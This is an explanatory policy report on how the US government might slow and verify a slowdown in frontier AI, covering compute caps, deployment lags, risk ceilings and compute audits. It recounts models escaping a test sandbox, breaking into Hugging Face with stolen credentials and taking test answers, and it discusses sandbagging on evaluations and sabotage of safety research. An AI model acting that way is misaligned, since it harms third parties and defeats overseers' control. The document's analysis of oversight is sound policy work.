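# What it would take for the US government to verify and sustain a slowdown in frontier AI

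## What a slowdown would mean and who is asking for one

A slowdown in frontier AI is any measure that delays when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Advocates often call a slowdown "pacing". For years they were mostly AI skeptics, academics and opponents of data centers, but founders and chief scientists of the leading companies had joined them by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Advocates want the US government involved because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and because a company that promises to slow down has no good way to prove that it has.

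### How a frontier model is made

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start random. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of text and other data in batches. For each batch, they calculate the error in the model's output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. This goes on for weeks or months. Running the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff, is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference.

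Capability research is the larger body of work around the training run. It covers everything that makes models more capable, such as running small trials to test ideas, producing training data, and writing training software. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, now do part of this work. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) mentions two other cases. OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent, and the model Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. The share of code written by AI does not measure how fast research moves, since people may still choose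 what to build and wait weeks for experiments to finish. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI.

All of this consumes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and engineers give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six: two operations per weight to produce each output, and four to work out the correction. For a model with 200 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens of data, that comes to

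6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 800 years to complete such a run, and ten thousand of them would take about a month.

Governments interested in slowing AI look at compute first because of those quantities. Ideas and data can be copied at almost no cost, and skilled people change employers. Advanced chips, by contrast, are physical objects that only a handful of firms can design and manufacture. A developer has to buy thousands of them, house them and supply them with as much electricity as a town uses, and each step leaves records. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has can also calculate the most FLOP it could have performed in a month.

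Compute is only an input, and better algorithms reduce how much of it a given capability requires. Anthropic therefore proposed a regulatory framework, described by The Decoder, whose compute thresholds would be reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with thresholds based on what models can do. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. An agent that answers a customer's question and an agent that designs the next model both run inference, so a rule that limited only training runs would miss a growing part of capability research.

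### Pausing, slowing and preparing to slow

A pause stops work on more capable models for a time. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme for frontier developers, would have companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model failed. It drew on a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A prohibition is stronger because it has no end date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. According to AI Safety Newsletter, the signers would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable.

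Other forms of slowdown let the work continue more slowly. A government might cap the share of compute that goes to capability research, or require developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei uses "pacing" in this sense, and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Building the capacity to slow AI development later does not itself delay anything. It means putting the measuring tools, inspectors, legal authority and agreements in place before anyone decides to use them. People who think a slowdown is premature can support this preparation, and many who signed the best-known appeal of 2026 did so on that understanding.

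### The calls of 2026

The appeal followed a security breach. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own work. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it later emerged that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The damage was small, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's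 chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

The US government had also begun to intervene, suspending two of Anthropic's models for several weeks under export controls. Employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, and it had 1,324 signatures by August 2. Its one request, quoted by Willison, was for Washington to back international work on the technical means and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers' reason was that competition puts pressure on each company and each country not to slow down on its own.

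They did not ask any company to slow down now. They named no date, no capability level that should trigger action, and no agency to take charge. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party's support. That restraint is a large part of why the list of signatories is so broad. In statements collected in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was too soft for a danger that large.

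The signatures are better evidence of worry among senior staff than of a settled view across the companies. By one count on the day of publication, which took employee numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. However, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request as companies.

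Amodei's essay of September 12 went further, because it called for a slower pace now. Amodei gave two reasons, the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet. The essay also takes up an old objection to slowing down, that nobody could say what the extra time was for. Amodei agrees that the objection was sound in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter, and argues that current models show those failures in abundance, so that a further year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

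1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, or embedded evaluators, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
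3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed only to the first step, which checks conduct but does not itself slow anything. The limits on speed come in the second and third steps, which depend on other companies and on governments.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, all agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). They did so within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their social media posts bound nobody, though OpenAI did commit to embedded evaluators, as *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated* (Huamani, 2026) reports. In a September 4 letter on the New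 York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, which they thought was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Pressure also came from inside the companies. Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

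### The case against

A slowdown would delay the benefits of more advanced AI. In his essay, Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, a slowdown of a year or two would delay cures for people who are ill now. Whether a slowdown is worth that harm depends on how large the risk of catastrophe is and how much the added time would reduce it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. A great deal of money is also at stake, since roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

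President Trump objects to a slowdown because of competition with China. Asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins", and blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that he said would not happen. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies treat the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress is divided.

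Amodei shares part of the premise. In the September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. China's response to the essay shows how hard that condition is to meet. Its commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Chinese researchers who object that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at once. The two aims can fit together, since a longer lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety, but they are a poor opening offer because China would have to accept falling further behind before any cooperation began.

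A third objection is that the companies asking for a slowdown may want to limit competition. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told them to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, and opposes any approval process that would displace it. Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but less well for the catastrophes Amodei describes. An agreement between two or three companies also would not bind a rival that declined to join.

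The worry about who gains from the rules is harder to dismiss. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his prediction that such a threshold would eventually cover startups far smaller than the leading companies. A fixed threshold will cover more firms each year as chips become cheaper. In July Microsoft led a separate open letter, signed by 235 companies, defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signatories warned that relying on a few closed providers weakens competition and creates single points of failure.

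Some writers distrust the AI companies without opposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic leads that race and is preparing to go public. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that the main barrier to a pause is that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

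### What a lasting slowdown needs

The companies' endorsements settled none of the practical questions. A slowdown needs a rule that is precise enough for companies to know what they may not do and that does not simply protect the firms already in front. It also needs a way to verify compliance without relying on the companies' word, and the legal power to impose the rule on developers who never volunteered. Finally, it needs incentives to sustain it, because investors, rivals and fear of China would put pressure on it from the start, and a company that broke the rule while the others kept it would gain the most.

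## Rules that could slow frontier development

Companies improve their models with chips, researchers, data and, increasingly, their existing models. A rule that slows development has to restrict at least one of these, or require a company to convince someone else that it can safely keep using them. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who favor a slowdown, published the fullest set of options in *How to pace the US frontier*, a week after the employees' open letter. The group would probably start with a pause, because it is the easiest rule to enforce, and replace it with more selective rules as the government learned to run them.

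### A full pause

A full pause covers every frontier model, including those a company keeps for its own use. One way to write the rule is to let companies use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. Any chips they didn't need for that would sit idle. Inspectors would have to confirm that the customers were real, but they wouldn't have to judge the purpose of any research project, because none could use the chips. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation.

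Some progress would continue during a pause. Engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies could generate and store training data for later use. A pause would also stop any safety research that needs compute. If the rules exempted safety research, inspectors would have to decide which projects deserve the exemption.

Timing a pause is also difficult because nobody knows in advance when extra time would be most useful. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a pause that comes too early stops progress while safety work still achieves little, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. The essay favors limits that a government can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country could resume development in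 a worse position than when it stopped.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are large. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that research should stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement, and should resume only if negotiations fail. Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Amodei expects large safety gains from a year or two of extra work, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

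### A ceiling on the size of training runs

A government could instead forbid any single training run above a set number of FLOP. A company could still use as many chips as it liked to run experiments, produce data, improve its algorithms and serve customers. Inspectors can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips it uses, their speed and how long they spend on it. Inspectors also have to know about every large group of chips the company could use, or the company could do the forbidden run on chips they don't know about.

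A ceiling could be set at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take ten thousand advanced chips most of a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed ceiling would soon restrict many companies besides the leading ones.

The main weakness of a ceiling on training runs is that research continues while large runs are on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that no finished model uses yet. When the government allows a large run, the company applies them all at once and capability jumps. In the meantime, China could steal them. Better algorithms also make the ceiling less effective, even if everyone obeys it.

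### A research compute cap

A research compute cap limits all of a company's capability research to a set share of its compute, including the work that a ceiling on training runs misses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a hypothetical company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on customers. Under the cap, capability research gets 19 percent and customers get 51 percent, and safety research and programs that detect misuse also get more. The company's capability research slows, but it has more chips to earn money with, which makes a cap easier to accept than a pause.

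Minimum shares of computing for other uses can achieve the same thing. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from having to judge whether research mainly improves safety or capability. That is very hard to judge, because much research improves both and the company knows far more than the auditor about which effect is larger. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would pay for all the computing and then give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. But companies won't want to test safety methods on their newest systems if they then have to publish how those systems work. The group would therefore let auditors approve some redactions,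 and would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raise it once the publishing rules worked.

The case for taking safety research's chips from capability research is less clear. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a regulator limits both the services that customers lose and the delay to any new capability. When full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers the chance to 51 percent. When it carries a 25 percent chance, the same shift lowers it to 14 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. Gan's regulator may not delay a capability past a deadline, so the result doesn't cover a long slowdown. It does weigh against guaranteeing customers a high minimum share of compute,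 because safety research couldn't use the compute reserved for them.

Any rule about shares also depends on a clear line between a company and its customers. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, report the work as serving a customer, and then buy the data. It could also train on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. Auditors could enforce the bans only by tracing what the chips were doing and where the output went. Leicht thinks limits on inputs look fairly easy to game.

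A fixed share also permits more research every year as the company adds chips. Say a company cuts capability research from 64 percent to 15 percent of its compute, while its total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The amount of research compute is back to its old level after *t* years, when

0.15 × *g*ᵗ = 0.64, so *t* = ln(0.64 / 0.15) / ln *g*.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, uses the same projection as the AI Futures Project, in which compute grows by about 180 percent a year. That makes *g* equal to 2.8 and *t* about 1.4 years, or 17 months. If compute only doubled each year, the period would be 25 months, and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth was likely to slow soon because of economic uncertainty and longer development cycles. The cap would still have an effect after 17 months, since without it the company would have more than four times as much research compute. But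 its researchers would have as much computing power as on the day the cap began, along with better algorithms and better AI assistants.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to limit the growth of research compute as well as its share of all compute. It models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of that length. A fixed share lowers research compute once but does not change its growth rate, so in a model of this kind progress would slow for a while and then return to its old rate. The model also assumes that better software alone cannot set off ever faster progress. If it can, a fixed share would restrain development even less. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting research to 10 percent of what companies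 spent on compute at the end of 2026, which avoids the problem because the limit would stay the same however many data centers they built later.

How much a cut slows research depends on how far people and AI agents can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

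With the same labor, a cut from 64 to 15 percent would slow research to about half its former speed (a factor of (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52). Research would slow further if some of the labor came from AI agents running on the same chips. Tadepalli was responding to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. A company has good reason to buy more chips for its researchers when they become more productive, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half once those chips are counted separately. This strengthens the case for restricting compute, although the exact share depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute.

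### Limits on the models that do the research

A deployment lag makes a company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. The company may train, test and sell the new model right away, so customers would get it before the company's own research staff could use it. The lag would also keep the newest model away from work on its successor, where a model with bad aims could sabotage safety research or pass its aims on.

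People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development may accept a lag, because it would slow research only slightly if they are right. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one when models improve slowly. The faster models improve, the worse the old model is by comparison, and the more the lag slows researchers who have to rely on it.

Enforcement requires auditors to see what AI models are doing inside the company and decide whether it counts as AI research. In the disclosure proposal, Lifland adds that auditors need an account of all the compute, because otherwise a company could run a restricted model on hidden chips. A company could also get around the rules by borrowing a rival's newest model, or by having a customer do the research and send back the results. Exemptions create more loopholes. California's SB 27, which would impose both a cap and a lag, exempts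 models below 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a new model of that size can probably outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

Under a capability ceiling, companies may not use a model for AI research if it scores above a chosen level on a test, although they may still build and sell it. Unlike a waiting period, which lets companies use better models for research as time passes, a fixed ceiling keeps the best permitted model at the same level, so it holds research back more and more until the government raises the ceiling. The AI Futures Project thinks one country acting alone could sustain only a fairly high ceiling.

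The score has to be hard to fake. The group suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of a model's ability, plus some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might still train its model to do badly on questions about AI research. To catch this, auditors could train the model further on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. They could also have AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to fail. Westover suggests avoiding tests altogether by banning any model made after January 2026 from AI research.

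### A maximum level of risk

Caps and lags slow all research, dangerous or not. A risk ceiling would instead let a company go as fast as it liked, as long as outside assessors judged the danger low enough. The assessors, working as embedded evaluators, would estimate the chance that the company's work over some coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, and a company above the limit would have to reduce its risk, for instance by withdrawing a model or adding safeguards. The ceiling would give a company reason to choose a safer design even if that design needed ten times as much compute, whereas a cap on research compute would discourage that choice.

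The AI Futures Project offers 1 percent per company per month as an illustration. It assumes that development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the rule could lower this to about 40 percent with three companies at the frontier. If each of the three ran a separate 1 percent risk every month, the total would reach 40 percent in 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

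But a slowdown is meant to lengthen this period. Over three years, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 66 percent, so a monthly limit needs to be paired with a limit on total risk. The group itself calls its figure enormously high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Westover doubts that assessors could apply a risk ceiling today, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them for approval, and dangerous work would probably continue with official approval. Assessors could also favor one company over another, which is harder to do with a cap that sets the same percentage for everyone. And a rule that restricts development only once a model looks dangerous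 may take effect too late. The AI Futures Project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule in August, but warned that it would take longer to prepare. Both texts support starting with cruder limits while a science of risk assessment develops.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic voluntarily tried two measures of this kind in November 2026. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment,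 the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that is a fair measure of Anthropic's commercial risk. The delay has a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland puts the median at two to three days and notes that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is smaller because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can apply the findings once pretraining starts.

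### How much time the rules would buy

That estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI research, which simulates how AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate the delay to superintelligence, while Larsen and Dean estimate the delay to an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress through recursive self-improvement.

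| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
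| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent research compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Requiring researchers to wait before using a new model has a modest effect on development because they can keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse. The total delay can still be longer than the wait, because each model that arrives late is also late in helping researchers develop the next one.

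Advocates of slowing down built this model, and Gould and Bostock used it too, so their results aren't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges. The figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. Larsen and Dean describe their one-year figure as a rough estimate, and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. The dates also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In ronbodkin's adaptation of the model, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027 if AI systems quickly develop good judgment about research results that are hard to measure, and in February 2029 if they develop it slowly. In the slower case, a lag would slow development less, because models a few months old would remain nearly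 as good as new ones.

Caps and lags also slow progress at different stages. The AI Futures Project compared a nine-month lag with its minimum shares for customers and safety research, starting when AI had fully automated software engineering. It assumed that capability research would get 5 percent of compute and that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. The minimum shares slowed progress more than the lag did at lower levels of capability, but less at higher levels. A cap reduces research compute immediately, whereas a lag has its full effect only once new models are much better than old ones.

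The group would rather have the extra time late, when each month carries more risk and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. Extra time early is still valuable if companies can't yet protect their models, because rivals then have less to steal. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever was clearly easier to pass.

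## Auditing how companies use their computing power

Most of the rules described so far depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. The company can find this out, but outsiders have to rely on what it tells them. In November 2026 Lifland argued for verified compute allocation disclosures ("compute disclosures"), which are regular reports of how a company used its compute, checked by an outside auditor. Larsen and Dean published a detailed procedure a week later. They wrote it quickly and are not very confident in any single detail, but the basic idea is fairly ordinary. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) had already listed the amount and allocation of computing as things outsiders could verify now or soon.

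### From a log of jobs to a published report

The company first records every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the job's owner, the type of chip, when the job ran and how many chip-hours it used. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Entries for research jobs also identify the code and data, while entries for inference identify the model and the text it processed. A sample entry shows a training job, owned by one researcher, that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Because AI agents now start jobs too, the log links each research job to the agent that launched it. Otherwise an auditor might see an assistant answering an engineer's question and miss the experiments it then ran.

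The company then converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's older H100 chip:

total H100-hours = sum over chip types of (hours on that chip × its ratio to an H100).

The ratio used to convert newer chips into H100 equivalents can change the result. Suppose a company has equal numbers of H100s and a newer chip, all in use, and uses only the newer chips for capability research. If each newer chip counts as 2 H100s, capability research takes 67 percent of the company's compute; if each counts as 2.5, it takes 71 percent. The right ratio can differ between training and inference, so a company could choose the one that makes its capability research look smaller. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios.

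Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Jobs that run models to help with capability research count as capability research too. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, chips that are out of service and chips in new racks that haven't been switched on. Auditors have to check these chips as well, because a chip listed as idle could be running a hidden job.

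The result is a breakdown like this one, for the proposers' hypothetical company:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Programs that detect misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% |

The last row belongs with capability research, which brings the true total to 66 percent.

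The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen research projects that it had not counted as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the supporting records, and the company would have to list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

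Lifland considers the verified records essential and their publication only desirable. An auditor could tell a regulator that a company was obeying a cap without revealing its exact shares to anyone else. Publication would help most before any law existed, because a company that chose to slow down could prove it to its rivals, who might then be willing to do the same.

### Why other rules need the same records

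An auditor has to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't also using chips they can't see. Lifland thinks nearly every rule short of switching off the chips requires both checks, even if the rule doesn't mention compute.

Under a deployment lag, the auditor must confirm that no job inside the company uses the new model for research before the waiting period ends. The auditor would use the job log to tell the company's own jobs apart from its customers'. The log is also useful for rules about safeguards. For instance, a company required to monitor its AI agents could switch off the monitoring on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Safeguard rules also need a penalty for companies that don't comply, such as a halt to large training runs, and somebody has to verify that halt.

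The overall shares of compute that go to training and inference may be too coarse to reveal covert AI development. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that they are, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual jobs that nobody can forge afterwards. That argument assumes the hardest case, two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The percentages in the proposed disclosure do summarize a log of individual jobs, but the company writes that log. Its staff could leave out a job or change a label, and an auditor who saw only the log might never know. Technical checks on the chips could confirm the entries for hardware the auditor knows about, but finding other hardware requires evidence from outside the log.

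### How a report can go wrong

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to report its compute use has modest reasons to misreport it, but once a cap applies, it can gain an advantage over its rivals with every research job it passes off as something else.

Misclassified research is one of the main concerns behind the proposal. A team might describe an experiment in training models more cheaply as a test of reliability. This can happen without anyone lying outright. If managers want a low research share, employees will tend to give each doubtful job the convenient label, and a small bias across thousands of jobs adds up. Under the proposal, the company would therefore have to state explicitly that it has not misclassified research, which would make it harder to claim confusion later.

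A company could also move research onto outside compute by renting chips it doesn't report or paying a contractor to run experiments. The total in its log could then be wrong even if every entry was accurate. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could help catch some of this. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied developers who split up or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation, and concluded that cloud providers could probably detect this. A provider would find it harder to detect a contractor who sells only the findings, because the contractor's jobs would look like any other customer's research.

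Customer data creates a different problem, because a job's proper category can change after it has run. Answering a customer's question is a service, but if the company later trains a model on that conversation, or on a paraphrase of it, the same computing has also produced training data. The log therefore has to record whether the text is used for training, and an auditor would have to compare that record with the data used in later training runs. Some customers also require the company to keep no record of their conversations, so the log contains no transcript of them. A company could hide research by labeling it as this kind of traffic, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as contracts and payments, that a real customer was using the model.

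### What a 6 percent error would allow

Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This probably means 6 percent of a company's total compute, since the disclosure divides up all of it. The estimate rests on their own reasoning about how well the extra measures would hold up against determined cheating, so it is better treated as a target for auditors than as a measured error rate.

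For a company with 500,000 chips of equal speed, 6 percent is 30,000 chips running continuously. Over a two-week report, that is 10 million chip-hours out of 168 million. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the 30,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

So the error could hide a very large training run if the company could gather all the misreported compute in one place. A single job of that size would be easier to notice than thousands of mislabeled experiments, which are probably the more likely form of cheating.

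How much damage this does depends on how strict the cap is. Under a research compute cap of 15 percent, a company that hid another 6 percent would be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the rule allows. By Tadepalli's formula, and with the same labor, a company that previously used 64 percent for research would then do research at about 61 percent of its former speed, instead of 52 percent. The cap would still achieve most of the intended slowdown. Under a 5 percent cap, hiding another 6 percent would give the company more than double the research compute the rule allows. Auditing of this quality might support a moderate slowdown but would be a weak basis for something close to a pause.

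The error would be much less serious if it were measured against a smaller base. If it were 6 percent of the reported research share, a company reporting 15 percent would be using at most about 16 percent of its computing power for research. Any law that set an accuracy standard for auditors would have to specify the base.

### When safety research also improves capability

Better auditing cannot settle every classification, because some research both improves safety and makes models more capable. Researchers may be able to use the same tool to learn why a model deceives people and why it makes mistakes in arithmetic. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and companies now use it to make their products more useful. Even an honest auditor with complete records could have trouble classifying either project, especially before seeing the results.

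Larsen and Dean propose to count a project as capability research if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Companies would then gain nothing by attaching a safety purpose to ordinary research. Taken literally, though, the definition would put a lot of valuable safety research under the cap, where it would compete for chips with work that makes money. Larsen and Dean think the exact line matters little as long as the exempt work can't produce large gains in capability, but someone would still have to judge which gains are large.

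The random sample of projects would help with crude violations. If a fraction *f* of the exempt research compute is really going to capability research, and the company describes 30 projects, the chance that at least one of the mislabeled projects appears is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰.

The chance is 96 percent when *f* is 10 percent. When *f* is 2 percent, it falls to 45 percent for a single report, although a company that kept cheating would face another draw two weeks later. Once the project is drawn, a reader still has to recognize it as capability research from the company's own description. If the project has mixed effects, even a truthful description might not settle whether it counts as capability research.

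The AI Futures Project hoped to avoid this judgment by having companies publish their safety research. Publication removes much of the temptation to cheat, but a company can still use a discovery before publishing it, and a head start of a few weeks matters when the leading companies are a few months apart. The auditor must also make the judgment whenever a company asks to redact part of its work, deciding whether the redaction protects a trade secret unrelated to the results or hides the useful part.

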